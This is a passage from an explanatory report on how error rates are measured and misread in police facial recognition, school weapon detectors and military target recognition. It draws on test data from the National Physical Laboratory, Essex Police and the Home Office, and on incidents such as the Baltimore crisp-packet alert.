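The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of errors. George Doddington, an American speech researcher, proposed a rule of 30, under which a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. The rule follows from the standard deviation of a count of *k* independent errors, which is about √*k*, or 1/√*k* as a share of the count. The 90% margin is 1.645 times that share, which is 30% for 30 errors and 62% for seven.

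At the measured rate, the laboratory would have needed about 17,000 independent passes to record 30 false alerts. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, for which it expects a tenth as many false alerts, it would have needed about 171,000. It therefore used a watchlist much longer than any that police had used in live operations.

The 430 or so misses give a much firmer estimate. The laboratory puts TPIR at 89.3% with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 87.5% to 91.1%. Seeded tests measure misses well but are poor at measuring rare false alerts, which are easier to measure in ordinary use. The Perth cameras scanned 1.38 million faces, enough to reveal many false alerts had they occurred, but nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed.

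### Ten walks by one person

The passes were not independent, because each volunteer made about ten of them. The laboratory's breakdown by group implies that one Black woman triggered five of the seven false alerts, on half of her passes. Two men triggered one each. Without her, the test would have produced two false alerts in about 3,978 passes, and the published estimate for a watchlist of 18,000 would have been about one in 20,000 instead of one in 5,700.

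Some faces are more likely to cause false matches. In the earlier test of NEC's software, at a threshold of 0.62, one woman caused both false alerts. Mansfield notes that a few such people are not unusual in biometric systems. A future crowd will contain different people, so predicting its false alerts requires knowing how often people like her turn up. Her ten walks reveal a lot about her face but provide very little evidence of how common such people are.

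The National Physical Laboratory calculated its standard error from how much the false alert rate varied between volunteers, rather than treating all the passes as independent. The standard error came to 0.13 percentage points. Assuming independence would have given about 0.07.

Halving a standard error takes four times as many independent observations. Comparing the two standard errors on that basis shows that the 3,988 passes, which included repeated walks, gave only about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. Subtracting two standard errors from the estimate would put the lower limit below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. A rough alternative is to apply the exact method to 1.8 false alerts in 1,050 passes, which is the same rate.

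| What is counted | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per pass, all passes independent | 7 in 3,988 | 0.07% to 0.36% |
| False alerts per pass, adjusted for repeated walks | about 1.8 in 1,050 | 0.02% to 0.66% |
| People with at least one false alert | 3 in 401 | 0.15% to 2.2% |

The third row instead measures the chance that a person has at least one false alert in about ten walks. It needs no adjustment, since each volunteer counts once. The adjusted interval in the second row is only approximate, because three people are too few to show how much false alert rates vary in a whole population.

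The 34% precision calculated in the example of a million passers-by, 100 of them on a watchlist of 18,000 images, is much less exact than it looks. Dividing both limits of the wider interval by ten, as the laboratory does for a list of that size, gives between about 19 and 660 false alerts. With 89 true alerts, precision could be anywhere from 12% to 82%.

The same problem affects tests of speaker-recognition software. *The Impact of Data Dependence on Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Wu, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes how using the same subjects many times changes the standard error. An earlier edition of the biometric standard, ISO/IEC (2006), bases the rule of three and the rule of 30 on the assumption that comparisons are independent.

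Counting video frames can mislead far more than counting repeated walks. Suppose a supplier reports that its detector never mistook a lorry for a tank in 100,000 frames, about an hour of video. The rule of three appears to limit the error rate to 0.003%. But if only 12 lorries appeared in that hour, thousands of the frames were nearly identical pictures of the same lorries. Counting each lorry once gives an upper limit of 22%. A buyer should ask how many different objects, people, places and days a test included before looking at the number of frames.

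### What zero false alerts can show

At threshold 63, the Corsight software raised no false alerts. By the rule of three, 3,988 independent passes without an error give an upper limit of 0.075%, or one in 1,330, on the false alert rate. Dividing by ten for a watchlist of 18,000 images gives one in 13,300. The laboratory's results put the expected rate at less than one in 20,000, a stronger claim than zero false alerts can support.

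The laboratory may have inferred this from threshold 60, where two false alerts gave an estimate of one in 20,000. Raising the threshold can't add false alerts, so the rate at 63 is no higher than the rate at 60. But the rate at 60 is very uncertain. Both alerts came from the woman who caused five at threshold 55.

The laboratory found that the false alert rate roughly halves each time the threshold rises by 3.5. Seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 would therefore imply about 1.4 at 63. If false alerts occurred independently, about one test in four would show none by chance, so the zero recorded at 63 doesn't show that they stop at some particular threshold. With volunteers as the independent units, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 0.75% on the share of people who would have a false alert at 63 in about ten walks when compared against a list of 180,000 images.

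### Dividing by ten

The laboratory estimated the false alert rates for watchlists of 18,000 and 1,800 images by dividing its measured rate by ten and 100, without running the software on lists of those lengths. It assumed that a low rate grows in proportion to the length of the list. This gives a sensible first estimate of the average over many shorter lists, but there are three reasons why it may not hold for a particular list.

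Dividing the false alert rate by ten gives the lowest average rate that removing nine-tenths of the list at random could produce, because some people resemble several faces on the list. If only one image causes a false alert, it remains on the shortened list 10% of the time. If two images score above the threshold, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With five such images it is 41%. The saved Corsight results contain only the best match for each appearance, so they do not show how often one appearance matches several images. However, when Mansfield tested NEC's software on still photographs, one volunteer matched five different people in the filler set with scores above 0.6.

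The false-alert rate can also differ widely from the average, depending on the list. Suppose each of the three volunteers with false alerts at threshold 55 had matched just one image. About 73% of all possible random lists of 18,000 would contain none of the three images, so the test would produce no false alerts. But 10% would contain the image that resembled the woman, and she alone would cause five false alerts. That is 0.13% of passes, which is above the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000. The average over all these lists is one in 5,700, but hardly any list would produce a rate close to it.

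Finally, the filler set has about 30,000 images from each of six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women), but police do not choose their watchlists by taking a random tenth of such a balanced collection. If a Black woman's false matches are mostly with other Black women, her risk depends on how many Black women are on the list. A list of 18,000 with 6,000 images of Black women would reduce her false alert rate to a fifth of the measured rate, instead of the tenth expected from a random sample. Mansfield also reports that poor-quality watchlist images had caused more false alerts in previous deployments.

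Mansfield used a better method than simple division for the NEC software. He counted the false matches with each of the six groups separately, multiplied each count by the share of that group's images that a real list would contain, and added the results. For a hypothetical Metropolitan Police watchlist of 10,000 people, with a mix of groups based on arrests, he estimated about one false match in 4,300 searches for Black men and less than one in 10,000 for White men at a threshold of 0.60. Simple division had given one in 6,000 for everybody.

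Researchers could also test the step directly by replaying the Corsight footage against many random lists of 18,000 images and against lists with a realistic mix of people. This would show how much the rate varies from list to list, but it would still involve the same 401 volunteers.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The laboratory also compared false alert rates between ethnic groups, using the full watchlist of 180,000.

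| Threshold | Black | Asian | White | Demographic variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.98% | 3.27% | 0.30% | significant |
| 45 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% | significant |
| 50 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0.00% | significant |
| 55 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.00% | not significant |
| 60 | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | not significant |

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. That probability was below 0.1% at threshold 40 but 24% at threshold 55, so the laboratory could not rule out luck at 55. The rates at 55 may still differ, because a small test often fails to detect a real difference.

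Only three people had false alerts at threshold 55, two of them Black and one Asian. If ethnicity had no effect, three people picked at random from the 377 Asian, Black and White volunteers would include no White person about 17% of the time, so the absence of White people is by itself weak evidence that ethnicity affects false alerts. But the test could hardly have produced strong evidence with three people. Even if all three had been Black, which would happen by chance 2.5% of the time, an evaluator would want to see more cases.

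The results are consistent with both groups having a false alert rate of 0.1%, but also with Black people having a rate ten times as high as White people. For Black volunteers the standard error was 0.46 percentage points, so their true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 1.4%. White volunteers had no false alerts in roughly 1,670 passes, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.18% if the passes were independent.

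The results at lower thresholds make it more plausible that the difference between the groups is real. All the rows in the table come from the same volunteers and software, and each higher threshold leaves fewer of the same alerts. The order of the groups does not change between 40 and 55, and there is no obvious reason for the underlying difference to vanish just where too few cases remain to measure it. The difference may shrink in absolute terms, though, and if false alerts become rare enough for everyone, it will affect very few people.

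The laboratory considers the software "equitable" if any statistically significant difference has negligible consequences for the people affected, and it counts a result that is not significant as a pass. At threshold 55 the software passed with a watchlist of 18,000. At 50 it failed, because the difference was significant and the estimated false alert rate for Black women was 0.27%, above the one-in-1,000 limit. This rule makes a smaller test easier to pass. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, the difference at 50 might well not have been significant either. The laboratory recognises this danger and says it recruited 401 people because fewer would have made real differences harder to detect.

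A stricter approach would treat the software as unacceptable until testing showed otherwise. The evaluator would first set the highest acceptable rate for any group, then require each group's whole interval to lie below it. If the limit were one in 1,000 with a list of 18,000, it would correspond to 1% with a list of 180,000, assuming that the rate rises in proportion to the length of the list. At threshold 55, the interval for Black volunteers reaches 1.4%, so the software would not pass. This does not prove that the software is unfair, and a larger test might show that it meets the limit.

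The laboratory states that there were too few false alerts at a threshold of 55 to reveal differences between groups. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, omits this qualification. It lists 50, 55 and 63 as the thresholds at which the laboratory considered fairness and reports that the differences at 55 and 63 were not significant, but it gives no result for 50.

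Another of the laboratory's caveats works in the opposite direction, because it means that some reported differences may be due to chance. The laboratory compared both kinds of error by gender, ethnicity and age, and each comparison had a 5% chance of giving a significant result even if there was no real difference. It did not correct for making several comparisons. It reports eight at threshold 40, and a simple correction would lower the significance limit from 5% to about 0.6%. The differences in false alerts by ethnicity, gender and age would all still be significant, but a small difference in recognition between ethnic groups, with a p-value of 4.3%, would not.

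### Five sunny days

Recognition rates also varied between the five deployments. Both programs processed the same footage, with Corsight's threshold set at 55 and NEC's at 0.60.

| Deployment in 2022 | Volunteers in Corsight test | Corsight TPIR | NEC TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 71 | 84% | 90% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 60 | 91% | 91% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 89 | 85% | 83% |
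| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 136 | 93% | 89% |
| Cardiff, 13 August | 45 | 91% | 94% |

Corsight's miss rate was more than twice as high on its worst day as on its best, and the variation was statistically significant. On Oxford Street it changed by seven percentage points within a week. 7 July was the worst day for Corsight's software but an ordinary one for NEC's, so a police force can't assume that a location which suits one supplier's software will suit another's.

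Different volunteers attended each day, so the effects of the place, the crowd and the volunteers themselves are hard to separate. The National Physical Laboratory points out that more Black volunteers came on 28 July, Corsight's best day, which may have raised the recognition rate for Black people overall. Mansfield found a similar problem in the NEC results, where the youngest volunteers had the lowest recognition rate, but most of them were cadets who attended on 16 July, when the street was most crowded. On that day NEC's software recognised 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres and 91% of taller ones, probably because the crowd hid shorter people from the camera.

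This variation matters to a force that wants to know how well the software will do on its next deployment. The interval of 87.5% to 91.1% is for the average rate among people like the volunteers under the test conditions. A prediction for a new day has to be based on the five daily rates, which have a standard deviation of four percentage points. A simple 95% prediction interval runs from about 77% to nearly 100%. Testing on more days would narrow this range far more than adding walks on the same five days.

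Even this range applies only to days like the five in the test, which were all bright and dry enough for some volunteers to wear sunhats and sunglasses. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* that official tests are a poor guide to how such software performs on a rainy street or in a packed stadium. They credit the laboratory's earlier study with using live settings, but object that it had too few people aged 12 to 18 and no children under 12. The Corsight test has the same gap because it used the same volunteers. The software may have done slightly worse because it was tested on saved video, in which Mansfield noticed compression faults that a live camera feed would not have. The laboratory also left out the officers who decide whether to act on an alert, so its false alert rates count the software's mistakes before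 any officer has reviewed them.

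## What errors have police and security systems made?

The 401 volunteers who walked past the street cameras also posed for photographs, which the National Physical Laboratory used to test software that searches old custody photographs for British police. The results, which became public in December 2025, showed that the software returned wrong matches far more often for some groups than for others. Much less public test data exists for weapon detectors, so outsiders know about their errors mostly from incidents.

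### Searching the Police National Database

After a crime, retrospective facial recognition compares a still picture, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with stored photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), British forces run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of candidates for a trained operator and an investigating officer to look through.

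The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in a test database of 180,000 images, and 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs were not. Without a threshold (a minimum similarity score for a match), the right person was the top result in all but three of the searches for people in the database. But a search without a threshold returns somebody even when the person isn't in the database, so police need one to filter out false positives.

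At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Nearly all the false positives for Black volunteers came from searches for women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
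| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that at some settings Black women had false positives almost 100 times as often as White women. That is correct for a threshold of 0.80, but the ratio is uncertain because the standard error for White women is as large as the rate itself, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for all the false positives. A second White woman with false positives would have roughly halved the ratio.

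The ratio also falls to about five at a threshold of 0.70, even though Black women are much worse off there. The gap in percentage points, which grows from about 10 at 0.80 to 57 at 0.70, is a better guide to the harm.

A threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the software missed some groups more often than others. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Black men, who had few false positives at 0.80, had the lowest recognition rate at 0.90, 83.0%.

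In this kind of search, a false positive is mainly a risk to people whose custody photographs are in the database, because police may start to treat them as suspects. The laboratory calculated which groups the top wrong candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the people police searched for had the same mix of groups as the people they arrest.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top wrong candidates |
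|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Black women's share of the wrong candidates would be about nine times their share of the arrests. If police instead searched for equal numbers of people from each group, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory points out that the choice of whom to search for can therefore matter more than the algorithm's bias. The test database held equal numbers of images from all six groups, so these shares would differ in a real database with a different mix.

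### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for possible matches. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, or from about 14,000 searches a month to 3,500.

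The laboratory's figures suggest that most of the lost leads were false. In its test, the software still found 91.9% of the people in the database at a threshold of 0.90. If it did as well in real searches, and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, at most about 15% of searches (14 / 0.919) could have been for somebody in the database. The other 41 of the original 56 percentage points would have been searches that returned only wrong people.

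The forces may still have lost many good leads, because a correct match can score much lower with a blurred frame from a shop camera than with the sharp photographs used in the laboratory. The laboratory's recall figures therefore don't describe real searches. The Home Office relies on one of these figures when it states that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database.

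The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting is. In the test, recall reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database produced a false positive.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database. If the false positive rate grew in proportion, even the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20%. This is a very rough estimate, because the mix of people and the quality of the pictures also differ.

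The Home Office replied that the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and added that two people check every match. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite regular meetings.

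Cognitec responded that the police database runs version 5.5 of its software, while the current version is 5.9, and that upgrades since then have significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Biometric Update). That may well be true, but the laboratory tested the version that police were using.

### A replacement with no errors in the test

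The new algorithm comes from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test on the same photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong match was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no misses and no false positives for any group.

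A perfect score says little about how the two products differ, so it helps to compare them at thresholds where both make mistakes.

| | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| TPIR, everyone | 99.0% | 100% |
| FPIR, everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| FPIR, Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| FPIR, White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| FPIR, Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Idemia's software has a similar overall error rate to Cognitec's but spreads false positives much more evenly across demographic groups. At this threshold, it produces more false positives for White people than Cognitec's does, and Black women still have the highest rate. The laboratory did not find the differences at this threshold statistically significant.

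Some errors are likely in use, for several reasons. The laboratory identified the error-free range from the test results, so the same range might produce errors on other photographs. The test included only 401 people, and by the rule of three, up to about 0.75% of people could have false matches even though a group of that size had none. The volunteers' faces were also in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the laboratory warns that police may need a different threshold for poorer images.

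The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and the laboratory excluded comparisons between them from the false positive results. These comparisons scored in the usual range for two pictures of the same person. If the database held only one twin, a search for the other would probably return the wrong twin at any of the "perfect" thresholds.

In its *Summary* (2025) of this test, the Home Office promised to base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and to monitor the results in use. It planned an operational trial for early 2026.

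A much larger American test had found similar differences between algorithms. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one-to-many searches of American police photographs, Black women had the highest false positive rates, but a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups. Buyers can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing an algorithm carefully.

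A system's owner can also make its errors worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retailer whose staff confronted and sometimes banned customers after false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and poor safeguards before the system went live.

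### Holyhead and Essex

The Home Office has also tried live face recognition at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales. Its log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, covers sessions in that month and the following February. The system scanned 10,264 faces and raised two alerts, both correct. With no false alerts, the 95% upper limit on the false alert rate is about one in 3,400 (by the rule of three), within the police guidance of one in 1,000.

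In the log, two of the February sessions have no alerts but one intervention and one "arrest or disposal" each. Either somebody forgot to enter two alerts, or officers stopped two people for another reason. The total is so small that two missing alerts could double the number of correct alerts.

Essex Police stopped using its cameras after August 2025. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts and four false ones over 76 deployments, which used the Corsight software at a threshold of 55. By these figures, about 99% of alerts were correct.

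Essex Police paused its use of facial recognition cameras because of a study it commissioned from the University of Cambridge. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes how 188 actors walked past working police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system found only 50.7% of those on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory had measured 89% for the same supplier's software at the same threshold, using saved video.

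Essex's 350 correct alerts imply that its cameras missed about 43 people if recall was 89%, or about 340 if it was 50.7%. Neither group of volunteers was a random sample of wanted people, but the Cambridge test used Essex's own vans, so its recall figure is probably closer to what the force achieved.

False alerts were also much rarer in Essex than the laboratory's results would suggest. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 57,000 faces for a watchlist of 1,800 images. At that rate, Essex would have had about 45, but the force counted four. Faces may have scored lower in live use than in the laboratory's replay. This would explain both differences, because lower scores reduce both false and correct alerts, much as a higher threshold does.

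The Cambridge researchers found that the system recognised Black participants significantly more often than others, and men more often than women. It therefore missed more of the White people on the watchlist, which is an unusual bias. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black, and that this needs further investigation.

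False matches followed a similar pattern. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, while Black participants accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If six people were drawn independently and at random from those observations, at least four would be Black only about 3% of the time. The researchers called the result "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right for six cases.

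Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is more reassuring than this evidence justifies. The force claims that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications, but the Cambridge researchers thought the imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone. It also says the National Physical Laboratory found the software equitable at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65, but the laboratory assessed fairness at 50, 55 and 63.

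The force kept its threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. The laboratory calculated that lowering it to 51 would raise recall by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points, and Taylor advised that the gain was not necessarily worth the extra false alerts. The 0.23 figure appears to come from the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 images. With 18,000 images, the increase would be only about 0.023 points. His advice still holds at that lower rate, because in a crowd of a million with 100 listed people, the change would produce about 230 extra false alerts and find fewer than two more listed people.

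Essex had earlier planned to set the threshold for its Corsight software "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but that number came from the test of NEC's software. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so the NEC result could not support any threshold for Corsight's. Biometric Update reports that Big Brother Watch spotted the mistake.

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026, after the supplier had worked on the software. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the supplier's figures of 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and no false matches. Alerts were three to four times as frequent as before the pause. The new software may find more people, or the police may have used longer watchlists or chosen places with more wanted people. Only another test with known people in the crowd could distinguish between these explanations.

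### How a cancelled alert brought armed police to a school

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed a 16-year-old pupil outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a camera system mistook his crisp packet for a gun. The American company Omnilert makes the system, which runs on more than 7,000 school cameras in the county and flags each suspected gun for safety staff to review. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of these events.

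| Time | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review | The model's false positive |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it | None |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | The organisation acts on a cancelled alert |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon | The police respond to a false report |

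Reviewers corrected the model's mistake within two minutes, but eleven minutes later the principal acted on the false alarm. Principals receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", so a false alarm can reach someone who can call the police before the reviewers have finished, and the cancellation then has to reach that person too.

The school system is responding with training. Administrators with concerns must now call the head of school safety, and the police will remind school officers of the procedure after hours. The schools could also withhold alerts from principals until a reviewer confirms them. This would have prevented the incident, but it would delay the principal's warning by a minute or two in a real attack.

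Whether an error rate includes this case depends on what it counts. The model produced one false positive, but the reviewers approved no false alerts, so a rate based on approved alerts would exclude the case. A rate based on police responses, the measure that would matter to the pupil, would include it. Omnilert acknowledged a false positive. It maintained that the process had worked as intended because a human had checked the image quickly, but this is a fair description of only the first two minutes.

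With so many cameras, some false alarms are almost inevitable. If the county's 7,000 cameras run all day, they total 168,000 camera-hours. Even one false alert per 100,000 camera-hours would produce more than 600 a year, and somebody could make the same mistake with any of them.

ZeroEyes, another American gun-detection company, also has staff who check images before alerting a school. In December 2025 they passed on an alert about a pupil carrying a clarinet at a Florida middle school, and the school went into lockdown. A co-founder of the company denied that this was an error, arguing that it is better to send a warning when in doubt. That policy may be sensible, but the alert was still a false positive, and the human check failed as well as the model.

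### Is a gun that no camera saw a miss?

In January 2025 a pupil shot and killed a fellow pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The Omnilert software on the school's cameras raised no alert for his gun. The gun was reportedly never in a camera's view, so Omnilert argued that its software had not failed to recognise it.

It is reasonable not to count Antioch as a miss when evaluating the detector alone. A model can't find an object that is not in its images, and an evaluator who compares two models should give both the same images. But Antioch was a miss for the warning system the school bought, which also depends on where the cameras are and whether a gunman keeps his weapon under his coat.

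Suppose that gunmen enter 20 schools. In eight cases the gun is clearly visible to a camera, and the software detects it in six.

| What counts as a miss | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only guns visible to a camera | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| Every gun brought into a school | 6 / 20 | 30% |

The supplier could truthfully advertise the share of visible guns that the system detected, but a parent would probably assume that the figure covered all guns. Publishing both figures, with the share of guns that were visible (40% here), would show where to spend money. A perfect model would still detect only 40% of all guns, so most of the improvement would have to come from more cameras or from searches at the door.

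The visibility rule also needs to be defined before testing starts. A gun might appear for half a second, or so far away that it covers only a few pixels. If the supplier decides afterwards that such a gun did not count as visible, it can remove its worst failures from the calculation.

### Walk-through scanners

A scanner at the door can detect a gun under clothing or in a bag before anyone draws it. In Baltimore City, people pass through such scanners about 14,000 times a day. About 30% of these entries raise an alert, but staff find almost no weapons.

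That makes about 4,200 alerts a day. If staff found one weapon every day, which is probably far too high an estimate, only one alert in 4,200 would be correct, a precision of 0.024%. Searching a bag after each alert would then be worthwhile only if a missed weapon did about 4,200 times as much harm as an unnecessary search. Many people would accept that ratio for a gun in a school, but at 30 seconds each, the searches would take 35 hours of staff time a day.

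The figures don't measure recall. The scanners may find few weapons because they miss them, or because few people carry weapons, perhaps knowing about the scanners. If staff ignored the scanner and searched 30% of people at random, they would find about 30% of the weapons with the same effort. The scanner has to do better than this to justify its cost, and testers would have to carry mock weapons through it to find out whether it does.

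In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, an American company that sold scanners to schools, of falsely claiming that the scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. According to the complaint, a pupil at one school carried a seven-inch knife past the scanner and stabbed another pupil with it. The school then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

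Evolv's settlement with the regulator barred the company from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case concerned past marketing language and that the regulator had not challenged the technology's basic effectiveness. But schools had bought the scanners partly because of that marketing, which made a claim about error rates by saying the scanners could tell weapons from laptops.

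### Which suppliers have published error rates?

Independent British tests, each commissioned by the police or the Home Office, have now measured both false positives and false negatives for face recognition from NEC, Corsight, Cognitec and Idemia. Before its own tests, Essex Police relied on American results that Corsight supplied during procurement. Jennings explains that, without an agreed national standard, each force had to make "reasonable endeavours" to obtain independent evidence from its supplier.

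The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls for all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the watchlist. Tests of a supplier's algorithm can't reveal watchlist bias.

The gun-detection companies Omnilert and ZeroEyes do not appear to have published independently measured rates of misses and false alarms comparable to the British results. Their customers hold some of the data, since every cancelled alert is a recorded false positive. A school district could publish the number of alerts per camera each month without helping attackers. Measuring misses would require staged tests with replica guns.

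One small outside test has measured how often Evolv's scanner misses weapons. The BBC reported in 2023 that an American sports-security centre had carried large knives through the scanner 24 times, and that the scanner missed them 42% of the time. That is ten misses, with a 95% interval for the miss rate of 22% to 63%. The estimate is very uncertain and applies to an older version of the scanner, but even at the lower limit, more than one large knife in five would get through.

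## What is known about errors in military target recognition?

Outsiders could test Evolv's scanner by carrying knives through it, but they can't run similar tests on a military drone's software. Public evidence about errors in automatic target recognition (ATR) comes mostly from textbooks on test methods, interviews with people who built or used the systems, and investigations of strikes that killed civilians.

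### How military testers state performance

Military testers usually report the probability of detection (recall) together with the number of false alarms per unit of area searched or per hour. They need both, because a system that reported a target at every pixel would have a 100% probability of detection, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out.

Testers also measure the probability of correct classification, which is the number of objects the system labels correctly divided by the total number it labels. A confusion matrix shows which types of object the system mistakes for which others. In this hypothetical test, the system has detected 300 vehicles, 100 of each of three types.

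| Actual vehicle | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "lorry" | Labelled "armoured carrier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Lorry | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| Armoured carrier | 25 | 5 | 70 |

The system labels 245 of the 300 vehicles correctly, so its probability of correct classification is 82%. On a road with 280 lorries, ten tanks and ten armoured carriers, this would rise to about 94%, because the system is good at recognising lorries. But it would label about 19 vehicles as tanks, of which only eight would be tanks, so a commander who attacked all 19 would hit about as many lorries as tanks.

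The classification figure also leaves out vehicles that the system never detected. If the test range held 600 vehicles and the system detected only 300, its 245 correct labels would cover 41% of the vehicles. A supplier could improve the figure by making the system report only its strongest detections, which are easier to label, but the system would then find fewer targets.

Very low false alarm rates are hard to verify. According to the ATR textbook, testers could confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre only by establishing what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which is not feasible. Connecticut covers about 14,000 square kilometres, so a test on that scale would produce about 14 false alarms at that rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate would still run from about 0.0005 to 0.0017 per square kilometre. Even at a rate of exactly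 0.001, a system would raise about 640 false alarms in a single search of a country the size of Somalia.

### Why a figure needs its test conditions

Engineers working on automatic target recognition (ATR) call anything that might affect performance an operating condition. Operating conditions include damage to the target, the position of its turret, and the sensor's viewing angle, which can range from steeply downward to along the ground. They also include the weather, the background, the system's own settings, and any tree line or earth bank beside the vehicle. Testers group images with similar conditions, such as day or night, and report the results for each group separately.

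Suppose a test includes 800 targets by day and 200 at night, and the system finds 90% of the daytime targets but only 40% of the night-time ones. Its overall probability of detection is 80%. With 200 targets by day and 800 at night, the same system would have scored 50%. A crew that flies only at night should expect 40% in either case, but can't work that out from the overall figure.

Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Six vehicle types, four distances, day and night, three kinds of weather and three backgrounds make 432 combinations. To show a miss rate below 1% in each combination, testers would need about 300 independent targets without a miss, by the rule of three, or about 130,000 targets in all. Collecting the images is often the main cost of developing an ATR system, since testers may have to pay for flying hours, hire foreign military vehicles and find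 people to drive them.

Some conditions are also hard to define. No measure of clutter, meaning objects that resemble targets, has fully succeeded. A scene that confuses one algorithm may be easy for another, so "80% detection in heavy clutter" could describe a difficult test or a mild one. Tests may also leave out things that happen in war, such as decoys, a change in enemy tactics or dead insects on the window in front of the camera.

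The textbook therefore treats a probability of detection as the result of a controlled experiment. This probability predicts future performance only to the extent that future images resemble the test images.

### Detection, classification and lawful targets

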